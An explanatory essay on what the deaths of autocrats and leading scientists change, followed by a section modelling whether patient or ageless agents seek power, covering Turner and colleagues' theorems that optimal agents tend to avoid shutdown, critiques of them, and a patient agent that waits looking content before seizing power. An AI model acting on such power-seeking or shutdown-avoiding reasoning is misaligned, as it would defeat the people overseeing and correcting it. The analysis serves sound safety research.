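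Measuring the effect of a ruler's death requires comparing these regimes with similar ones whose rulers stayed alive. Suppose regimes with equally well-established rulers normally have a 97% chance of surviving the year. A death would then raise the risk of collapse from 3% to 13%, a large increase even though most regimes would still survive.

The risk of collapse was greater where one man had dominated the system. According to Good Authority, 22% of highly personalized dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with strong parties or other institutions.

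Counting how many regimes survive five years after a ruler's death can also miss slow effects. The Soviet regime lasted more than six years after Konstantin Chernenko died, so his death would count as a case of continuity, even though it brought Gorbachev to power.

### Policies can still change

A ruler's death may change economic growth even when the regime survives. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, treated leaders' deaths from illness or accident as a natural experiment, since their timing has little to do with the state of the economy. They found 57 suitable deaths between 1945 and 2000 and compared average growth in the five years before and after each one, excluding the year of death.

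Growth often changes from one five-year period to the next for unrelated reasons, so Jones and Olken tested whether it changed more than usual when a leader died. Their measure was the average, over all the deaths, of:

(change in growth)² / (2σ²/T)

Here σ is the usual variation in a country's yearly growth and T is the number of years in each period. If σ is 6 percentage points and T is 5, chance alone would typically move average growth by about 3.8 points. The measure should be about 1 if leaders make no difference, but it was 1.31 for all leaders and 1.62 for autocrats. Democratic leaders had no detectable effect. When Jones and Olken moved the dates of death back by five years as a check, the unusual changes disappeared.

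In "Do Leaders Matter?", Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken estimate that an autocrat who is one standard deviation better than another raises growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. Over a twenty-year reign, that would make the economy about 50 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Inflation also changed after autocrats died, which suggests that they had controlled monetary policy.

Growth was as likely to get worse as to get better after a leader died. The average change across all 57 deaths was almost exactly zero, and neither the leader's age nor his time in office predicted its direction. On this evidence, keeping rulers alive would not lower average growth, but good and bad spells would last longer because death would no longer cut short the rule of excellent or disastrous leaders.

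The contrast between autocracies and democracies is less certain than the general result. Only 22 of the deaths were in democracies, so the test could easily have missed an effect there. Easterly and Pennings estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that leaders in non-democratic countries were no more likely to have statistically significant effects than leaders in democratic ones.

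The findings about regimes and growth are compatible, because a ruling group can stay in power and change how it governs. China's Communist Party survived Mao, but average annual growth rose from 1.7% under him to 5.9% afterwards. In Uzbekistan, President Islam Karimov died in 2016 after ruling since independence, and power passed smoothly to his prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev. The new government floated the currency a year later.

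Both lines of research also suggest that a ruler's death matters most where the ruler holds power personally. Jones and Olken found strong effects in autocracies without political parties and no effects in autocracies with parties, although Mao's China is an obvious exception. A party may pick a successor who thinks like the last ruler, or it may already have limited what that ruler could do.

Repression also tends to decline in the five years after an autocrat leaves office, especially if he ruled for more than twenty years, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in *After Putin*. But repression usually rises towards the end of such a long reign, so part of the decline may be a return to normal. Repression does not always decline, however. In Lyutova's interview *‘A very grim portrait’*, Frantz contrasts the Soviet Union after Stalin with North Korea, where Kim Jong Un carried out many purges after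 his father died.

War may be harder to change. Frantz thinks that if Vladimir Putin died in office, his successor would very likely continue the war in Ukraine. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but their data included too few wars to rule one out.

### Why rulers avoid naming an heir

An autocrat who wants his policies to survive him could train a successor and announce the choice early. Few do, because a named heir has a reason to seize power instead of waiting and attracts supporters who could help him do it. This is known as the crown prince problem.

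The heir's choice depends partly on how likely he is to inherit by waiting. Let d be the yearly chance that the ruler dies, and r the yearly chance that the heir drops out first, because the ruler replaces him or because he dies himself. The heir's chance of inheriting is roughly:

d / (d + r)

The table applies this to an official whom the ruler can easily dismiss and to an eldest son whose place in the succession is fixed by law.

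| Heir | Ruler | d | r | Chance of inheriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Elderly | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Eldest son | Elderly | 5% | 0.5% | 91% |
| Official | Does not age | 0.5% | 5% | 9% |
| Eldest son | Does not age | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% |

If a coup had a 40% chance of success and failure were no worse than never ruling, only the official under the ageless ruler would attempt one. Real plotters risk prison or execution, so they need better odds. But the formula also leaves out the length of the wait, which could exceed a century under an ageless ruler and would test even an eldest son's patience. Longer lives could therefore make heirs more dangerous. Sandberg expects ageless dictators to keep falling for a similar reason, because he thinks the would-be dictators around a ruler eventually get fed up with waiting.

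In *Delivering Stability* (2014), the political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They argued that primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits, gives a king an heir who is young enough to wait and tells the elite in advance whom to support. A king's brother is usually about as old as the king, so he may never rule unless he moves against him. When kings are elected, no one knows who will succeed until the throne is empty. As Kokkonen and Sundell expected, fewer monarchs lost their thrones to rivals under primogeniture than under the other systems. Stable states may also have found primogeniture easier to adopt, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

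Modern autocrats who are not monarchs have had trouble when choosing either officials or relatives as successors. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan gave the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 but kept control of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and had some of his allies arrested. In Egypt, many observers think that Hosni Mubarak's plan to hand power to his son Gamal angered the elite and contributed to his fall in 2011. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017 when he seemed to be preparing for his wife, Grace, to succeed him. Other powerful people did not want to serve under Gamal Mubarak or Grace Mugabe, so these plans could fail even if neither relative plotted against the ruler.

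### Iran's succession and rulers' interest in longer lives

Iran changed its supreme leader in 2026 for only the second time since the 1979 revolution. On February 28, American and Israeli airstrikes killed Ali Khamenei, who had ruled since 1989. His son Mojtaba became supreme leader a week later but had still not appeared in public by July, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026). Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an AFP report from June, says he had never held a government post and that his written messages repeated his father's confrontational line.

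The regime and its public position therefore survived at least the first few months, but power within it may have shifted. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reports that a group of military, religious and civilian figures had been leading decision-making since the killing, and that it was unclear how much power the son held. The case is a poor guide to natural deaths, because a foreign attack can unite a ruling group that might otherwise quarrel over the succession.

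Some rulers have also shown an interest in living longer. In September 2025, a microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up a conversation between Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, who were both 72. *To them, ageing is a technical problem*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that Putin said through an interpreter that repeated organ transplants could let people grow younger and even achieve immortality. Accounts differ on which of the two then mentioned living to 150. Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, connects the remarks to a $26 billion Russian state program that includes work on printing human organs.

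Sandberg proposes term limits for leaders who no longer age. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite Kristin McKie's research on leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third tried to get around the limit, and about half of those failed, so the limits held in roughly five cases out of six. Term limits work less well against rulers who are already secure. Of thirteen autocrats who extended their limits between 1992 and 2009, twelve stayed for at least another decade or died in office. Putin reset his limit in 2020 and can legally remain president until 2036, when he will be 83.

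## What changes when a leading scientist dies

Death also removes scientists who dominate their fields. The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time". If Planck was right, an eminent scientist who never died could hold back a field for centuries.

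### Early tests of Planck's principle

Planck was thinking of the resistance to his own early work on heat, but that episode is a poor example of his principle. His ideas seem to have won general acceptance in little more than ten years, too soon for a generation to die. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win other physicists over, was fourteen years older than Planck, while the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older.

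In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's principle on British scientists' acceptance of evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Most of those who came to accept the theory had done so by 1869, and among them the older scientists took no longer than the younger ones. Those who still held out after 1869 were almost ten years older on average, but too few to stop the theory from spreading.

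Older scientists even accepted that continents move sooner than younger ones did. Peter Messeri studied 96 North American earth scientists and found that those who adopted the idea by 1963, when most of their colleagues still rejected it, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who did not. Younger scientists caught up only after strong new evidence appeared in 1966 and 1967. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025) suggest in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* that older scientists had safer jobs and so risked less by holding an unorthodox view. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier points out that the theory went from speculation to textbook example in about a dozen years.

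These cases all involve theories that scientists eventually accepted. A good idea that powerful opponents suppressed early on would not appear in such studies, so the studies probably understate how much resistance matters.

Faster turnover would not necessarily lead scientists to the truth either. In the computer model in *Social Effects in Science* (2009), older scientists rarely change their minds, and the community's opinion shifts when they retire or die. But when death rates are high, the scientists in the model can reach a consensus without evidence, because newcomers adopt each view in proportion to its existing support.

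### Subfields that lost a star

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested the principle on ordinary biomedical research instead of scientific revolutions. They argue that scientists have a lot to lose by resisting a revolutionary theory with strong evidence behind it, but that an eminent person may have more influence over everyday work, where the evidence is less decisive.

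"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studies 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes or academy membership. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or winning grants. Their average age at death was 61, and 185 died suddenly.

To find each star's subfields, Azoulay and colleagues took every paper from the star's last five years that listed the star as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. An algorithm then searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers by any author that had similar keywords, titles and abstracts. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had 12 last-author papers from that period and therefore 12 subfields. One subfield, on how yeast forms spores, contained 72 related papers. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields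 in total.

Subfields tend to grow for some years and then fade, so output might have fallen even if the star had lived. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared these subfields with 31,142 others whose stars were still alive. Each comparison began with a paper from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations and a star of about the same age. In simplified form, their equation is:

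E(y) = exp[β₁A + β₂(A × D) + controls]

Here y is the number of papers in a subfield in a given year. A is 1 after the star's death (or after the matching date in the comparison subfields) and 0 before it. D is 1 if the star died. The regression controls for the calendar year, the subfield's age and its lasting characteristics. The effect of the death is e^β₂ − 1.

For scientists who had never written a paper with the star, β₂ was 0.082, an 8.6% increase in output. For the star's former collaborators it was −0.232, a fall of 20.7%. The increase is relative to the comparison subfields, so it can occur even when output falls. For example, if the number of papers fell from 10 a year to 8 where the star lived and from 10 to 8.7 where the star died, the estimated effect of the death would be an increase of about 9%. The raw data show a similar pattern, with output declining in both groups but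 more slowly where the star had died.

Collaborators wrote only about 11% of the papers. In a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, they therefore wrote about two fewer and everyone else wrote about eight more. The overall gain of about 5% was not statistically significant at the usual level. The collaborators' decline and the others' increase both grew over time, and grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, followed the same pattern.

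### Who moved in

Most of the extra papers were influential. The table ranks papers by how often later researchers cited them, compared with all papers from the same year.

| Citation rank | Change in non-collaborators' papers after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
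| Top 1% | +38% |

Only the last three changes are statistically significant. An increase in routine work alone would have shown up throughout the table, so the pattern is fairly good evidence that the star's presence had kept out some strong research.

The extra papers came mostly from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. The star's existing competitors did not take over, although Azoulay and colleagues had expected them to. Many of the outsiders were experienced scientists from other fields rather than members of Planck's new generation. The outsiders worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research and on sources from outside it. Their papers did not usually overturn earlier work, at least by the disruption index, which has the weaknesses that Larrègue and Gingras described.

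### Why outsiders had stayed away

Few of these stars held posts from which they could have kept outsiders out by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were simply reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Suppose a project in a new subfield requires an outsider to put in resources worth 4, and is worth 10 if other scientists there accept it. With a 30% chance of acceptance, the project is worth only 3 on average, so the outsider stays away even if the star does nothing to block it. If the star's death raises the chance to 50%, the project is worth 5 on average and the outsider goes ahead.

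This explanation fits the finding that non-collaborators' output rose 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited half of the stars, but a statistically insignificant 4% after the deaths of the rest. However, nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away. A star can write hostile anonymous reviews or advise against hiring someone without sitting on a panel, and a more famous star's opinion would carry more weight. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence against official control than against informal control.

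Evidence from journals also gives some support to the idea that reviewers were not the main barrier. *Is novel research worth doing?* examined peer review at 49 journals and found that reviewers did not substantially disfavor novel papers, while editors tended to prefer them. But it also cites research showing that grant competitions tend to select against novelty. And an outsider who expects a fight may never write the paper, so it would never reach a reviewer.

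### When the star's collaborators keep control

After a star scientist dies, their collaborators could still keep outsiders away from the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues looked for this among the more highly cited half of the stars, dividing the subfields by how much influence the collaborators had before the death. The table shows how much non-collaborators' output changed after the death.

| Source of collaborators' influence | Less influence | More influence |
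|---|---|---|
| Seats on NIH grant panels | +14% | −8% |
| Editorials written, a sign of editing a journal | +16% | +9% |
| Share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

Outsiders entered less where collaborators were more powerful, but several of these estimates are imprecise. The 8% fall comes from only 9% of the subfields and is statistically compatible with anything from a 23% fall to an 11% rise. Outsiders also seemed to enter less where the scientists in a subfield mostly worked with one another, though that difference was not statistically significant.

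The pattern resembles what happens when an autocrat dies in office and supporters who want to keep their privileges agree on a successor. A scientist who knew death was coming could also have prepared allies to take over, which Azoulay and colleagues call "intellectual estate planning". However, their main results held for both sudden and expected deaths.

### What collaborators lose

When a star scientist dies, the scientist's coauthors produce less, even if outsiders gain. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (*Superstar Extinction*, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly at 67 or younger. Their coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% compared with similar scientists whose eminent coauthors lived, and it did not recover.

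The stars had an average of 47 coauthors each. If every coauthor's research output fell by 5% to 8%, the combined loss was about the output of two to four coauthors, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that coauthors suffered because they lost a source of ideas. The loss was larger for those who worked on topics similar to the star's and for those whose star was more highly cited. It was no larger for coauthors of stars with good connections at the NIH, or for the stars' former trainees, which suggests that losing a friend who could help with grants was not the main problem. Close and recent collaborators suffered only slightly more than others, so the need to replace a missing team member was probably not the main problem either.

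The 5% to 8% loss is much smaller than the 20.7% fall in the later study because it covers everything the coauthors published, while the 20.7% covers only their work in the dead scientist's subfields. Some coauthors therefore probably moved to other topics.

A leading scientist who never died could keep giving collaborators ideas but also keep discouraging outsiders. These studies cannot show which effect would be larger over a very long career.

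### Whether science gains

The outsiders did not publish more papers or win more grants in total after a star died. They wrote more in the star's subfields and less in others. Their new papers could have been more valuable than the ones they would otherwise have written, but citations are only a rough guide to that.

In the 2018 version of their working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", although they doubted that stars did more harm than good overall. They drew no policy conclusions in the published article, but noted that a dominant scientist may help a young field build on shared methods, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks early on. This incentive is a possible benefit of long careers, since the prospect of more years in charge would make leadership more attractive.

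The deaths of older stars also had little measurable effect. Most of the increase in outsiders' work followed the deaths of younger stars, perhaps because outsiders had already begun to enter the older stars' subfields. If a star's hold on a subfield weakens with age, ordinary aging already causes some of the change that Planck attributed to death. A scientist who never aged might then remain as dominant as the younger stars in the study were.

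Most life scientists work in small, fairly separate groups, so the results may not apply to other fields. In parts of physics, research depends on very expensive equipment, and whoever controls access to it could favor insiders after a leader's death. Mathematicians often work alone and might move between subjects more freely.

### Writers and Go players

Sobchuk and Beheim tested Planck's idea on fiction, using more than 23,000 English-language books from 1850 to 1940. A computer sorted the vocabulary of the books into 200 topics, such as war or the Wild West. They then divided the change in each topic's popularity into three parts:

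RΔφ = i(φ_I − φ) − e(φ_E − φ) + rδ

Here φ is the average share of an author's writing that went to a topic, φ_I is the average among newcomers, and φ_E is the average among authors about to leave. The rates i, e and r are those at which authors arrive, leave and stay. R is the growth in the number of authors, and δ is the average change in share among those who stay.

Suppose ten authors devote an average of 10% of their writing to war. Two who devoted 5% each retire and are replaced by two who devote 20% each, while the other eight each increase their share by one percentage point. The newcomers raise the average by 2 points, the retirements by 1 and the authors who stayed by 0.8.

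Across the real topics, changes by established authors accounted for 43% of the total effect, new arrivals for 38% and departures for 19%. Sobchuk and Beheim conclude that literature advances "one *birth* at a time". They suggest that departures had a weaker effect because writers tend to start at similar ages but stop at very different ones.

However, this method cannot detect newcomers who stay away because of an established author. If a famous novelist's death encouraged new writers to enter a genre, the calculation would attribute the change to their arrival, not to the death. The method also counts retirements as departures, so the 19% does not measure death's contribution.

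Beheim had earlier used the same method to study how one opening move spread among players of the board game Go. Turnover among players hardly mattered, because individual players changed their habits during their careers. A player with a bad strategy soon starts losing, while a novelist can ignore bad reviews for decades. Sobchuk and Beheim expect science to fall between Go and fiction, since scientists try to prove each other wrong but sometimes hold out against the majority.

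## Whether more patience means more power-seeking or more caution

An agent that expects a long future has more time to enjoy power, but it also has more to lose if it fails to get it. A simple model helps to separate the two effects. Suppose an agent can live quietly and earn 1 in every period forever. If it seeks power instead, it earns nothing for five periods and then 2 in every later period. The quiet life is worth 1/(1 − γ) to it and power is worth 2γ^5/(1 − γ), so seeking power pays when:

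γ^5 > 1/2

Power is worth more to the agent than the quiet life only if its discount factor γ exceeds about 0.87. With γ = 0.8, the quiet life is worth 5 and power about 3.3. With γ = 0.99, the quiet life is worth 100 and power 190.

A slower plan requires more patience. If the agent had to go without reward for forty years, its discount factor γ would have to exceed 0.983. A perfectly patient person with a constant 2% yearly risk of death has an effective discount factor of 0.98, which is slightly too low, so they would turn the plan down. An ageless agent with a 0.1% yearly risk of destruction would accept it.

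### A chance of ruin

Attempts to gain power can fail. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p and otherwise earns nothing ever again. The attempt now pays when:

2pγ^5 > 1

For the attempt to be worthwhile, γ must exceed 0.92 if the chance of success is 75%, and 0.96 if it is 60%. If the chance is 50% or less, no amount of patience is enough, because γ^5 cannot exceed 1. A longer future raises both the value of winning and the value of the quiet life the agent would be risking.

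The minimum is 50% because power doubles the reward in this example. If power multiplied the reward by ten, a very patient agent would accept any chance of success above 10%.

The agent may also improve its odds by waiting. Suppose it starts with a 60% chance of success, and each period of waiting cuts its chance of failure by a tenth as it learns and gathers allies. It earns 1 per period while it waits. The table shows the best time to act and how much more the whole plan is worth than living quietly.

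| γ | Periods to wait | Chance of success by then | Gain over living quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Never acts | – | – |
| 0.9 | 16 | 93% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 12 | 89% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 22 | 96% | 66% |
| 0.999 | 42 | 99.5% | 94% |

An agent with γ = 0.9 gains so little after five empty periods that it needs very good odds before it will try to seize power. At γ = 0.95 and above, more patient agents gain more from power but wait longer to seize it. The perfectly patient person with a 2% yearly risk of death would act after 16 years, and the ageless agent with a 0.1% risk would act after 42. Until then, the ageless agent might look much like an agent that was content with its position.

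### A theorem about power and its discount factor

These examples assume that the agent wants whatever power brings. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied what agents would do if nobody knew what they wanted. In their model, the world is a finite set of states, each with its own reward, and the agent moves between states to collect the largest possible discounted total. They measure the power of being in state s as:

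POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V* is the most reward the agent can get from now on, including R(s), and E is the average over many possible sets of rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future reward, which is all the agent can influence. The first factor converts this total into an average per period.

In their small example, the agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has an entrance and two further states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of these two states indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in one but has to leave the other after one period.

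If every reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state beyond the right-hand entrance has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The left-hand state where the agent can stay has a power of only about 7/12 when γ is near 1. Its power is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, because a very impatient agent cares only about its next move and loses almost nothing by being unable to remain in the other state.

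Patience also affects which first move is best. With γ = 0, only the reward in the next state counts, so no move has an advantage if all rewards come from the same distribution. With γ = 1, the agent considers only its long-run average reward.

| First move | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the right-hand room | 33% | 47% |
| Enter the left-hand room | 33% | 29% |
| Shut down | 33% | 24% |

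The theorem does not require this distribution. The right-hand room contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left, plus something more. If a set of rewards makes left the better move, swapping the rewards between the two rooms therefore makes right the better move. So among all the ways to rearrange a given set of rewards, right is better at least as often as left. Turner and colleagues prove this for every γ from 0 to 1, but they prove a strict advantage for right only when γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

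The paper's general results on avoiding shutdown assume γ = 1. It illustrates them with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules but replacing the score with arbitrary rewards. Suppose one move ends the game and another leads to 1,000 states where the player could remain. If all 1,001 states draw their rewards from the same distribution, the two moves are equally likely to be best when γ = 0, but ending the game is best in only about 1 in 1,001 cases when γ = 1. Patience matters because most of the states where the player could remain are many moves away.

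It is less clear how far the shutdown results apply to agents that are patient but not perfectly so. Turner and colleagues prove that their measure of power changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, but they leave open whether the same is true of how often an action is best. They also conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

The theorem covers only agents that always choose the best action, which few real agents do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extended the results to a wide range of other ways of making decisions.

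### Patience does not determine what an agent wants

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues give no extended argument for the conjecture about resources. An agent that wants to keep its options open has some reason to avoid shutdown, but not necessarily to take everything from everybody else. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could reduce the agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

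Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's own reasoning, most sets of rewards would then favor going to Dreamland, and this tendency would be strongest for the most patient agents. If Dreamland had ten states in the small example, entering it would be the best first move in a third of cases with γ = 0 and in about 76% with γ = 1. A sophisticated agent might treat the ten states as one because they are so similar. But then the number of states an agent can reach would be a poor guide to what it will do, which would also weaken the argument about shutdown.

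Real agents also do not get their goals from a random shuffle. Suppose an agent values each period of being shut down at 3 and each period in any other state at no more than 2. It will choose shutdown whatever its discount factor, even though most rearrangements of its rewards would favor something else. Thorstad argues that training could make such goals much more common than they would be under a random shuffle. The effect of patience on power-seeking therefore depends on which goals training produces, which the theorem does not cover.

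Tarsney criticizes the theorems for assuming that an agent adds up discounted rewards over time. Tarsney's own framework has no discount factor and the agent cares about a final outcome, yet power is still useful for most goals. An agent can therefore have reason to seek power without being patient, in the sense of valuing later rewards highly, if it cares about an outcome that power would help it reach.

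Tarsney also shows that an agent will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is better for every goal. If its present position is worth 0.6, the stronger one 0.8 and the bad outcome 0, it should accept a risk of up to 25%. But the kind of power an agent wants depends on how it values outcomes. If it finds most of them nearly perfect, it will mainly want protection against the few terrible ones. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless will want a better chance at the few good ones. Tarsney leaves open how often agents would seek power when their chance of success is limited and failure would leave them much worse off. In the model with ruin, even a perfectly patient agent may refuse to seek power in such cases.

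### Rivals with a longer future to fight over

Patience can support peace when the victim of an attack can hit back, as in the repeated game between neighboring rulers. In several models it has the opposite effect, because they assume that a victory today makes the winner stronger tomorrow. In Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, conflict becomes more wasteful as the rivals value the future more. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, explain that war can break out even if both sides understand the situation perfectly, because a peaceful settlement divides what is available today but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

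McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, work out when this advantage is worth a war. In their model, two rivals compete for a prize every year and cannot make a binding agreement to disarm, so both keep paying for arms even in peacetime. War destroys part of the current year's prize, an amount D. The loser can never fight again, which saves the combined yearly cost of arms, A, in every later year. The rivals fight if those savings are worth more than the destruction:

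γA/(1 − γ) > D, or γ > D/(A + D)

The odds of victory do not affect this threshold, because the stronger side can always claim a larger share in a peaceful settlement. If war destroys as much as both sides spend on arms in ten years, they fight when γ exceeds about 0.91. If it destroys a hundred years' worth, the threshold is 0.99. In the hundred-year case, two perfectly patient rulers would keep the peace if their yearly risk of death were 2%, but fight if it were 0.1%.

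In the model, patient rivals also arm more heavily when they can choose how much to spend. If war destroys half of the year's prize, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles each side's spending on arms. The extra spending makes peace more expensive and war more attractive.

McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the Allies fought on until total victory in the Second World War because they wanted to rule out even a remote chance of an Axis comeback. They apply the same reasoning to lawsuits, since a company that wins once may discourage many later claims. These examples fit the theory, but leaders and companies also fight for other reasons, such as anger or poor information about the other side.

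A longer future can also delay agreement without causing a war. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, studied two states that have to choose between two deals before they can start cooperating. One state prefers the first deal and the other prefers the second, so each holds out in the hope that its rival will give in. Patience makes either deal easier to enforce, but it also makes holding out for the better one more worthwhile. When there is any delay at all, its average length is:

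t = g / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − g)]

Here g is the difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are the states' yearly costs of not cooperating, and r is the yearly discount rate, which is close to zero for very patient states. If g is 0.2 and each cost is 0.5, the average delay is about 2.2 years at a discount rate of 5% and about 11 years at 1%. The delay grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

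### A laboratory test

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Students played in pairs, and each chose either to split a prize or to let the computer pick a winner at random. The instructions did not describe the random draw as a conflict. The draw went ahead if either student chose it. The computer then decided by chance whether the match would continue for another round.

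Splitting earned each student 20 points per round. In the first round after a draw, the winner gained 40 points and the loser lost 30. In each later round, the winner gained 100 and the loser gained nothing. The average earnings per student were as follows:

| Chance of another round | Both split | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | 40 | 55 |
| 75% | 80 | 155 |

To earn the most on average, a student should switch to the draw once the chance of another round exceeds one third. In every session, students chose the draw significantly more often when the chance was 50% or 75% than when it was zero. Of the 72 students, 39 chose it more often at both higher chances than at zero, and another 8 fit a looser version of the prediction. Five never chose the draw and three always did, perhaps because of attitudes to risk or fairness.

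The experiment used the same three chances of another round as Dal Bó's earlier experiment in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*. In that one, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and were less likely to exploit each other when another round was more likely. The most important difference is probably that Dal Bó's players could punish one another in later rounds, while a student who lost the draw could do nothing. Together, the experiments are good evidence that people respond to a longer future in opposite ways depending on whether the loser can retaliate, but much weaker evidence about how often real rivals can eliminate each other. McBride and Skaperdas also expect patient rivals to have more reason to build courts and other institutions that would make disarmament enforceable.

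### Agents that can run out of resources

An agent may need to be careful even if it has no rivals. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when their resources run out. One example is an AI assistant that has a limited store of a user's goodwill and can give one of three answers in each round.

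| Answer | Possible changes in goodwill | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | +1 for certain | +1 |
| Moderate | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | +7 |
| Extreme | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | +4.5 |

If the assistant has plenty of goodwill, the moderate answer is best. But if it has only 10 units of goodwill left and one round to play, it cannot lose more than 10, so a loss of 100 is no worse than a loss of 10. The extreme answer is then worth 9 on average, compared with 8 for the moderate answer and 1 for the vague one.

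When the assistant has many rounds ahead and little goodwill, it does better by starting with vague answers. A 5% chance of ending the conversation reduces what it can expect to earn later by 5%. At about 7 per round, that is a loss of only 3.5 over the next ten rounds but 70 over the next two hundred. In the example, the assistant stops choosing the risky answer once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

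Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. Agents with few resources tend to take risks when the end is near and protect their survival when the end is far away, while agents with very large resources choose the option with the highest average reward. The risk-taking resembles that of an old ruler. Larger penalties do not necessarily prevent it. For example, changing the worst outcome from −100 to −1,000 would not affect an assistant with 10 units left.

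The model assumes that the agent knows all the odds, makes no mistakes and has only one kind of resource. The model also has no opponents, so it cannot show whether a patient agent would leave others alone. The assistant is cautious early on to build up goodwill, so that it can safely take the more profitable risk later. A patient agent can be careful about its own survival and still accumulate as much as possible.

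### When patience leads to caution

Whether failure is permanent makes a large difference. In the opening model, suppose that an agent whose attempt fails loses only the five empty periods and can then return to its quiet life or try again. The attempt is worthwhile in this case when γ^5 > 1/(1 + p). The table compares the discount factors the agent needs.

| Chance of success | If failure means ruin | If the agent can recover |
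|---|---|---|
| 75% | Above 0.92 | Above 0.89 |
| 60% | Above 0.96 | Above 0.91 |
| 50% | Never worthwhile | Above 0.92 |
| 10% | Never worthwhile | Above 0.98 |

When an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the threat of ruin deters even a perfectly patient agent. Without that threat, an agent with γ = 0.99 would keep trying until it succeeded. Laws and rivals that can permanently remove a failed power-seeker should therefore deter patient agents much better than those that only delay one.

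The effect of patience also depends on how long a victory lasts. The rivals in McBride and Skaperdas's model fight because the loser can never return. If the loser could rearm after five years, victory would save at most five years of spending on arms. A war that destroyed as much wealth as ten years of that spending would then never be worth fighting, however patient the rivals were.

A patient agent also has less reason to attack if it can gain power by waiting. A company whose market share grows every year can let its competitors decline. But if one of two rivals can expect to be stronger relative to the other in twenty years, the other can expect to be weaker and may do best to attack now. In the opening model, an agent whose chance of success starts at 70% and falls by two percentage points every period should act immediately if γ exceeds about 0.93 and never act otherwise. Longer lives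 could therefore make the rising side more cautious and the declining side more aggressive.

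## How far ahead trained AI agents work and plan

An AI agent does not age, so aging cannot shorten its planning horizon as it can a person's. How far ahead it cares about consequences depends mostly on its training and on what its users ask it to do. Most AI agents today are large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text) with access to tools such as a web browser. They can finish far longer tasks than they could two years ago, but this does not necessarily mean that they care more about the distant future.

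An agent's task horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It can be long even if the agent's planning horizon is short. A builder can work on a house for two years without caring what happens to it after the last payment, and an AI agent could likewise finish a month's worth of programming and care only about passing the final tests. A short task can also involve planning far ahead, as when a person spends an afternoon writing a will that decides who owns her house in fifty years.

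### How METR measures task length

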